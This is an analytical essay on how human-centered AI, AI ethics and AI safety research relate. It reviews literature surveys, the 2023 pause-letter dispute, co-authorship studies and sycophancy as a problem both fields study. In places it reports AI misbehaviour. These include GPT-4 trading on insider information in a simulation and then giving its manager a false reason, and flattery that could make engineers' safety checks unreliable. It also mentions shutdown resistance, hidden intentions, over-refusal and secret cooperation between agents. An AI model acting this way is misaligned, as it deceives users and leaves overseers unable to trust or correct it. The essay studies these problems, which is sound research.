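The research literature is similarly mixed. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) searched the proceedings of four conferences for "human-centered AI", "ethical AI", "responsible AI" and close variants. Two of the conferences, AIES and FAccT, specialise in the ethics of AI. The other two, CHI and CSCW, belong to human-computer interaction, and CSCW covers technology for groups and organisations. The search found 190 full papers, and the reviewers dropped 26 that did not really deal with these subjects.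 Two reviewers labelled the remaining 164 and grouped the labels into themes, without fixing the themes in advance.

| Theme (a paper can have several) | Papers | Share of the 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 94 | 57% |
| Fairness | 71 | 43% |
| Explainability | 41 | 25% |
| Human flourishing | 23 | 14% |
| Privacy | 19 | 12% |
| Security | 10 | 6% |

AIES and FAccT rarely published papers on flourishing, privacy or security, while CHI and CSCW covered a wider range of topics. Of the papers that reported a location, 47 covered North America, three Africa and one Oceania. Only 10 of the 103 papers that described their participants reported ethnicity, so readers often lack information they need to tell who was studied.

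The theme of flourishing also covered the people who label training data for low wages and the moderators who have to view disturbing material. A company could make its chatbot good for every user, and equally good for every group of users, and still treat these workers badly.

The review covers only papers that used its search terms, so its counts probably understate the amount of fairness research. For example, it would miss a FAccT paper on error rates that never mentioned "responsible AI". The search also dates from May 2023, before most research on companion chatbots was published.

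Some of the same researchers tried to bring the communities together at CHI that year. In *Human-Centered Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Tahaei, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023), sixteen people from universities and companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft proposed a special interest group under a merged name. They wrote that different communities used different terms for similar topics, and they left their own term loosely defined so that more people would join. The meeting was to last 75 minutes, with further meetings twice a year and possibly a symposium. That is enough time for researchers to find collaborators, but too little to settle whether a smaller gap justifies harming more people.

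The group's proposal also cites a survey in which a representative sample of Americans was more likely to value safety, privacy and performance, while practitioners were more likely to put fairness, dignity and inclusiveness first. This doesn't show that practitioners should care less about fairness, because most people in a representative sample are outside any given minority and may not notice discrimination against it.

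### Problems, methods or venues

Human-centered work examines how well a system serves people, while fairness research looks at the same problems to see whether the system serves some people worse than others. A company can answer both questions from the same records if it publishes the result for each group and the gap between groups. Publishing these figures would have exposed chatbot X immediately.

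Publication venue separates human-centered work from fairness research less clearly, since all four conferences in the review published work on both fairness and flourishing. One of the CHI papers found that child-welfare workers who could overrule an algorithm made decisions with smaller racial disparities than the algorithm alone would have produced. The paper addressed a standard problem in fairness research by studying how people work with a system, a method from human-computer interaction.

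The two fields differ most clearly in their methods. A fairness researcher needs to know which groups people belong to, and can sometimes audit a system from outside without asking its users anything, as the Meta study did. Someone studying well-being has to follow people for months and ask them how they are. Doing both is possible but expensive. Detecting a small average effect on loneliness already takes a trial of about 3,140 people, and detecting an equally small difference between the effects on boys and on girls takes four times as many, or about 12,560. A team that can run only the smaller trial may learn that a chatbot helps teenagers on average, but could easily miss that it helps girls less than boys.

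## How the field relates to AI safety research

Fairness researchers and human-centered designers mostly study systems that people already use. AI safety researchers do this too, but they also worry about systems that could deceive the people in charge of them or resist being switched off. Some researchers think these risks call for a separate field, while others see them as part of the old problem of fitting technology to people.

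### Is alignment a kind of human-centered computing?

Eric Gilbert of the University of Michigan takes the second view. In *HCC Is All You Need* (2024), Gilbert argues in little more than a page that alignment is a type of human-centered computing, the field that includes human-computer interaction. Alignment researchers want a complicated technology to do what people want, and Gilbert's field has worked on that problem for over 40 years. Its researchers have asked who "people" are, how to find out what they want, how stable their wants are, and how to tell whether a technology is good for them. Gilbert worries that alignment researchers are reinventing this work, and wonders whether anyone needs the word "alignment".

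Gilbert also states the claim as an equation, supposedly to observe the norms of AI papers. Put simply, alignment means choosing the system that minimises

∫ L(AI, h) dh

where *h* ranges over what people want and *L* measures how badly the system serves each want. The equation is partly a joke, but it shows where the difficulty lies. Somebody has to decide whose wants count and how to measure *L* before a computer can minimise anything, and human-centered researchers have long experience with both questions.

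The claim is harder to defend when users are satisfied but control is failing. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, mentions an example in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). In a 2023 experiment, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio. It often traded on a tip about an unannounced merger, although it had information that management disapproved of insider trading, and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The manager would have seen a profit and a sensible explanation, so managers in this position would probably say in a survey that they were satisfied.

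If *L* comes from the managers' ratings, the deception improves the score. *L* could instead count what the managers would object to if they knew about it, but then somebody has to discover the deception, and interviewing the managers won't reveal it. Researchers need tests in which they know more than the managers do, or ways to examine what happens inside the model.

Gilbert could fairly reply that human-centered computing involves more than satisfaction surveys. Shneiderman's audit trails and outside inspectors exist because users can't see everything, and most people want to keep control of their machines. But most user studies assume that a product behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, and safety researchers can't assume this. The off-switch game, for instance, models what a machine gains by letting a person stop it, and the human control that laws and governments demand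 depends on that incentive.

The full title limits the claim to "the sensible kind" of alignment. If worries about losing control don't count as sensible, the claim is true by definition. Without that restriction, it holds up well for teaching a chatbot what its users want but poorly for detecting a system that misleads them. Safety researchers still need Gilbert's field, because a person who approves 400 decisions a day is a weak safeguard no matter how honest the system is.

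### The distraction argument

Until shortly before he joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing. By that November, Häggström recounts, Aaronson had learned that the two communities "despise each other". That was an exaggeration, but they do have a dispute over attention and money.

Critics of safety research often make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

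1. AI already harms people, especially marginalised people, while its existential risks are speculative.
2. Money, public attention and skilled researchers are limited.
3. What goes to existential risk would otherwise go to present harms.
4. Existential risk should therefore get much less of all three.

The first half of premise 1 is well supported, but Häggström disputes the second half. He argues that people could build a machine far better than themselves at the mental tasks needed to take over the world, because evolution's crude search is unlikely to have found the best design for a brain. He also thinks engineers could build such a machine fairly soon. Unless they make sure its goals fit human values, it may pursue very different ones.

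Häggström supports the last step with two ideas from Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The first is that almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so an intelligent machine need not be kind. The second is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. He admits that this is not a mathematical proof.

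Critics can reply that training doesn't pick goals at random, so the rarity of human-friendly goals among all possible goals is poor evidence about the systems people train. This weakens the argument but doesn't show that the danger is negligible. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Nobody can check that probability the way anyone can count the women a face-analysis program misclassifies.

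Premise 3 is easier to test. Häggström points out that the two fields need not compete for a fixed pool of resources. Suppose a government spends £30 million on safety research and £70 million on ethics research. If the total stays at £100 million and safety research gets another £20 million because of alarm about extinction, ethics research drops to £50 million. If ministers respond to the same alarm by raising the total to £140 million, each field can gain £20 million. Häggström cites a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who found that AI ethics had gained attention and resources after that spring's publicity about extinction. But ChatGPT was drawing attention to every subject connected with AI at the time, which may explain some or all of the gain.

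Experiments can address that problem. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines and introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

Reading about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment and 0.25 in their third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group rated as more likely. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but that result was borderline after correction for testing many hypotheses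 and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

These experiments are good evidence that alarming headlines don't make people worry less about other things immediately after reading them. They don't show what happens to research budgets or ministers' time, which have tighter limits, so the distraction argument may still hold for a particular foundation or parliamentary committee.

Häggström also observes that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. He is partisan, as he mostly works on safety himself. One ordinary explanation for the imbalance is that researchers who are getting plenty of attention have little reason to complain. He also suggests that some ethicists' politics make it hard for them to recognise a risk to everyone, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

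Häggström's most practical proposal is an alliance against "accelerationists", who fear excessive regulation more than AI itself. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want AI to kill them share the problem that companies can't control their systems. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the safety community, doubts the alliance because many safety researchers would happily build superintelligence once they thought alignment was solved. Häggström concedes that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction from AI and kept racing to develop it. The published version of the essay, Häggström (2026), still attributes the conflict between the fields mostly to misunderstandings.

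### The scoping argument

The complaint against ethics research comes from engineers. Roytburg and Miller call it the scoping argument.

1. To make a system less harmful, developers need instructions that they can carry out and test.
2. Ethics researchers often recommend justice or inclusion without saying what to change.
3. Developers cannot build a general call for justice into a model.
4. Such research therefore gives them little help.

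Some ethics researchers agree with part of this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the field's papers by the risks they address and found 60 that addressed the risk of moral frameworks nobody can act on. But the second premise is untrue of much of the field. In the same study, 370 ethics papers offered or examined measures of fairness, and an engineer can calculate demographic parity more easily than "alignment with human values".

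The first premise leaves out anyone who isn't a developer. The best remedy for the classroom camera that guesses pupils' emotions may be a ban, which a legislator can write without changing any code. Some harms also come from how a company treats its workers or obtains its data. Criticism of these practices is outside the scope of the model, but it still applies to the company.

Safety researchers have a similar difficulty with their own tests. A precise test can be easier to use than a call for justice but still measure the wrong thing. Roytburg and Miller cite the charge of "safetywashing" against researchers who use benchmarks as stand-ins for moral standards.

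### The pause letter and the *Stochastic Parrots* authors

Both arguments reached a critical point in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

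The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its title compares such models to parrots because they produce likely strings of words without understanding them. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, accusing the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype".

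They objected that talk of powerful digital minds makes products sound more capable than they are and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. They listed present harms, including worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also pointed out that the letter named eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had paused, although eugenics had already done enormous harm.

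| Proposal | Pause letter | *Stochastic Parrots* authors |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training beyond GPT-4 | Yes | Not endorsed |
| Help people recognise synthetic media | Yes | Yes |
| Hold developers responsible for harm | Yes | Yes |
| Make companies disclose training data and model designs | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Fund technical safety research | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Give people affected by AI a say | Not mentioned | Yes |

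The two sides agreed on a surprising amount, and both wrote that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Gebru and colleagues exaggerated in claiming that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it mentioned propaganda and called for liability. They were right that it did not mention data workers and that it treated job losses as a question about the future.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, 2023). She also asked what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute answered both objections in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It suggested measuring power by the computation used in training, described present and future risks as "not mutually exclusive", and pointed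 to its support for the EU AI Act. The reply on computation was reasonable, but supporting that law did not change the letter's priorities.

People from the human-compatible, humane and older human-centred traditions joined the safety side of this quarrel by signing, so the two camps don't match the labels in this field. Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted on the text, signed, as did Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of his Berkeley centre. Other signatories included Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, and Yngve Sundblad, a Swedish computer scientist who had worked with graphic workers' unions on participatory design in the 1980s.

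The sharper critics have not moderated their position. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (2026), Emily Bender and Decca Muldowney call it "untenable" to recognise AI's harms while leaving room for responsible use. On that view, much of human-centered design is also a mistake, because it tries to improve products that people would do better to refuse.

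### A middle position

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a position that fits neither side of the 2023 quarrel. They describe people's views along two dimensions: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. The essay, published on 10 November, launched a research organisation called STABL.

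Many heads of AI companies take AI's power seriously but not the obstacles that delay its effects. The same is true of some of their fiercest critics, who see slowing capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. Others take only the obstacles seriously and want to protect existing professions and institutions from change. Kapoor and his co-authors want to take both seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Unlike people who would end the discussion there, they would also ask whether trials could be faster and still safe.

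They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so they don't accept the dismissive half of premise 1 in the distraction argument. They also treat alignment as only one of many defences and call resilience, society's ability to absorb an attack or failure, the most neglected. For example, a hospital that can work for a week without its computers is better protected whether a criminal, a software fault or a rogue AI shuts them down, so its managers don't have to decide which of these is most likely.

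The position develops one from *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. The newer essay gives more weight to the possibility that AI will automate AI research. It notes that expert reviewers rejected papers by AI agents, and says that agents do much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones.

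Safety researchers can object that resilience works only if a machine cannot get around the obstacles. The legal requirement to run clinical trials, which slows down companies, would not slow down a machine that ignored the law. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that even such a machine would need money, equipment and cooperation, which people can make harder to get. The old disagreement then becomes a more useful one about how capable the machine is and how quickly people notice, since these determine how much protection the obstacles give.

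### Who writes papers with whom

The quarrels of a few well-known people are weak evidence about everyone else. Roytburg and Miller studied whether ethics and safety researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 216 keywords, and used a language model to discard papers that weren't mainly about ethics or safety. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

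The keywords also determine whether each paper is classified as safety, ethics or both. For example, "reward hacking" is a safety keyword and "gender bias" is an ethics keyword. About 45 percent of the papers matched only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords, and 9.5 percent both.

The main result concerns homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with one another, and it shows a large division between safety and ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of the links between co-authors joined two people on the same side. If people had teamed up without regard to side, the share would have been about 51 percent, as calculated from the separate figures for each side (73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics).

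Those numbers probably overstate the divide, because co-authors share a paper that helps decide which side each is on. If two researchers each write three papers, one of them together, and choose each paper's subject by coin toss, they will end up on the same side 62.5 percent of the time, even though neither prefers a side. One of the study's checks shuffled the labels among authors, but shuffling doesn't reproduce this effect.

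Calling the researchers insular is also questionable, because 51 percent of those with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both sides. The published percentages are consistent only if the study assigned each of these researchers to the nearer side. Many of the collaborations counted as within one community may therefore include someone who works on both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller also measured the distance between researchers. Researchers who have written a paper together are one step apart, those who share a co-author are two steps apart, and so on. Of all pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent are within five steps of each other. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels on the same network, the share rose to 21.5 percent.

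| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are more likely to be connected than two ethics researchers. Part of the gap seems to come from ethics researchers working in smaller, scattered groups rather than from a barrier between them and safety researchers. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for same-side pairs is small enough that it could be due to chance.

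Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the links between the communities are extremely fragile, but their evidence for this is weaker than they claim. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two sides. With shuffled labels the figure is 52.9 percent, so most of the concentration has nothing to do with ethics or safety. Almost any research network has a few people who write papers with many others.

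They then removed the 100 best-connected authors, and the share of paths carried by the top 1 percent fell to zero. It also fell to zero with shuffled labels and in networks with randomly rearranged links. This is to be expected, because removing 100 prominent people removes most or all of the 46. The top 5 percent still carried 81.8 percent of the paths, compared with 77.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. The communities collaborate less than expected, but there is little evidence that their connection would collapse if a few particular people left.

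### What the papers are about

Researchers can work separately and still study the same topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the contents of 3,550 papers, about half from each side. They first distinguished four ways researchers deal with the division.

- **Radical confrontation** means trying to discredit the other side.
- **Disengagement** means refusing to discuss the differences, often by appealing to neutrality or technical work.
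- **Compartmentalised coexistence** means sharing conferences and committees while pursuing separate agendas.
- **Critical bridging** means stating the disagreements openly and working together where possible.

They favour the last and concentrate on shared problems, leaving aside whether the communities could share a worldview. They accept that confrontation can expose hidden assumptions and that compromise may weaken a necessary rule. The categories are hard to apply to the *Stochastic Parrots* response, which attacked the motives behind the letter but also named the proposals it agreed with.

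One researcher then read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned each paper up to three risks from a list. Bias in automated decisions was by far the most common risk in the ethics papers, appearing in 843 of them. Poor modelling choices were the most common in the safety papers, appearing in 282. Only 37 safety papers dealt with AI that improves itself, and 34 with agents that resist shutdown. The safety research collected in this study is therefore mostly about making machine learning reliable rather than about the risk of human extinction.

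Almost all the research on some subjects came from one group. Ethics researchers studied the surveillance of workers, whether people can appeal a decision, and AI's unequal effects on the climate. Safety researchers studied outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signals, secret cooperation between agents, and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reach an answer. But the study found that the two groups' work overlapped in seven areas, the six in the table and mistakes in specifying what a system should do.

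| Shared problem | Typical concern in ethics papers | Typical concern in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | People can't understand or challenge a decision | Engineers can't foresee a failure |
| Benchmarks | Scores hide unfair results | Scores hide weak or dangerous behaviour |
| Changing data | A fair system becomes unfair | An accurate system becomes inaccurate |
| Governance | Nobody is liable for harm | Nobody keeps the system reliable after release |
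| Training data | Nobody knows where the data came from | The model memorises data or fails to generalise |
| Misuse | People impersonate others or give unethical commands | Attackers get round a model's safeguards |

Ethics and safety researchers also both study how to learn what people value, an overlap that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call perhaps the most striking. They counted 114 ethics papers on finding out people's preferences and values, and 122 safety papers on modelling rewards or inferring them from behaviour. This supports Gilbert's claim about the sensible kind of alignment. The methods differ in that ethics researchers often involve the people a system will affect, which safety researchers hardly ever do.

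The two literatures also seem to be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh represented the meaning of each paper's title and abstract as a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. The two literatures grew more similar over the years. Safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper, with no matching movement the other way. One reason may be that safety researchers have taken up social questions. Another possible reason, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh raise, is that AI writing tools make all abstracts sound alike. Large language models have also given both literatures a common subject.

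One person sorted the papers by risk from their abstracts, so nobody can tell how often a second reader would have chosen different risks, and an abstract may leave out what matters most. The samples were also collected differently. The ethics papers are the complete output of FAccT and AIES, but safety has no such conference, so the researchers added 1,397 papers from selected laboratories, workshops and individuals to 383 from an earlier review. A different list of laboratories could have changed the picture of safety research, and perhaps the trend.

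### Where human-centered research falls in these counts

Neither study can show how human-centered research relates to safety, because both leave out CHI and CSCW. If a designer and an alignment researcher published a joint study at CHI, neither set of figures would include it. The 83.1 percent is also not evidence against Gilbert's claim, because most of the field he has in mind is missing from the data.

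Roytburg and Miller's keywords do capture some human-centered work under other names. Their ethics list includes "human autonomy", "attention economy" and "value-sensitive design", and their safety list includes "human feedback". A paper on whether a chatbot's feedback button respects users' autonomy could match both lists and count as mixed, although its author might think of it simply as design.

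Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count the Berkeley centre's papers as safety, which creates the opposite problem. This makes sense for a paper on shutdown, but researchers connected with the centre also carried out the Twitter audit, which a human-centered researcher could have done. Counting such a study as safety because of where the researchers work makes safety papers look more like ethics papers, even though no safety researcher has changed subject.

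A fairer comparison would include the human-computer interaction conferences, classify papers by their questions and methods instead of their authors' employers, and give human-centered work its own category. At least two people would also need to sort a sample independently. Until then, the numbers show a division between two areas neighboring the field, but show little about the field itself.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

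The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), with Russell as its president, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Roytburg and Miller addressed their study to its members, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name it as an example of a community that could combine technical and social expertise.

Roytburg and Miller praise its purpose but note that even its call for papers tends to put ethics and safety in separate tracks. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's terms, that is closer to coexistence than to bridging. Someone could attend for two days, hear only from people they already agree with, and wrongly believe that the two fields had engaged with each other.

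Roytburg and Miller suggest joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. They also want shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups fairly. The benchmark is the better idea because it makes researchers confront the trade-off between these goals. A model could resist attacks by refusing more questions, but the refusals might fall mostly on people who write poor English. The co-author rule is easier to satisfy superficially, by adding a name to a paper. The two studies collected their data too early to show whether the association has changed how people work.

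### Sycophancy, a problem both sides claim

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is a good test of whether the fields can work together, because it could belong to either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list it as a safety risk, under failures of control, and found five papers on it. They list emotional dependence on AI as an ethics risk and found 17 papers on it. But flattery may be one reason the seventeen-year-old becomes dependent.

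Suppose a student shows a chatbot a weak history essay. She gives the answer a thumbs-up 60 percent of the time if it says her argument doesn't hold together, and 75 percent of the time if it says the essay is excellent. A company that trains its model on those ratings will teach it to flatter her, and she may not learn that the essay is weak until her teacher returns it. Something similar happened in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

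A safety researcher sees a model that has learned to produce answers its raters like instead of doing the task well. This researcher worries less about the student's essay than about the same behavior when the rater is an engineer checking whether the model is safe. If the model gives engineers the answers they hope for, their checks are unreliable. An ethics researcher would ask who is harmed by the flattery, whether it works better on lonely or less educated users, and why the company released the model. A human-centered designer would watch what the student does with the advice and test whether her next unaided essay is better.

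All three could use the same experiment. The company could train one version on immediate ratings and another on ratings that students give after getting their essays back. Researchers would then compare the students' later work, check the results for different groups of users, and test whether each version reports honestly to its engineers. If delayed ratings reduced flattery in both the feedback to students and the reports to engineers, the same change would help the student and the people supervising the model. If they helped only the student, that would be evidence that safety needs its own methods.

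The agreement could still break down over monitoring. To catch a model that flatters or manipulates people, a safety team may want to read many real conversations, including one in which a teenager talks about her loneliness. An ethics researcher could object that the teenager never agreed to this, and a designer could add that she will stop confiding in the chatbot if she finds out. The company could ask for consent, remove names, or test with invented users, but each of these makes it easier to miss the rare conversation that goes badly wrong.
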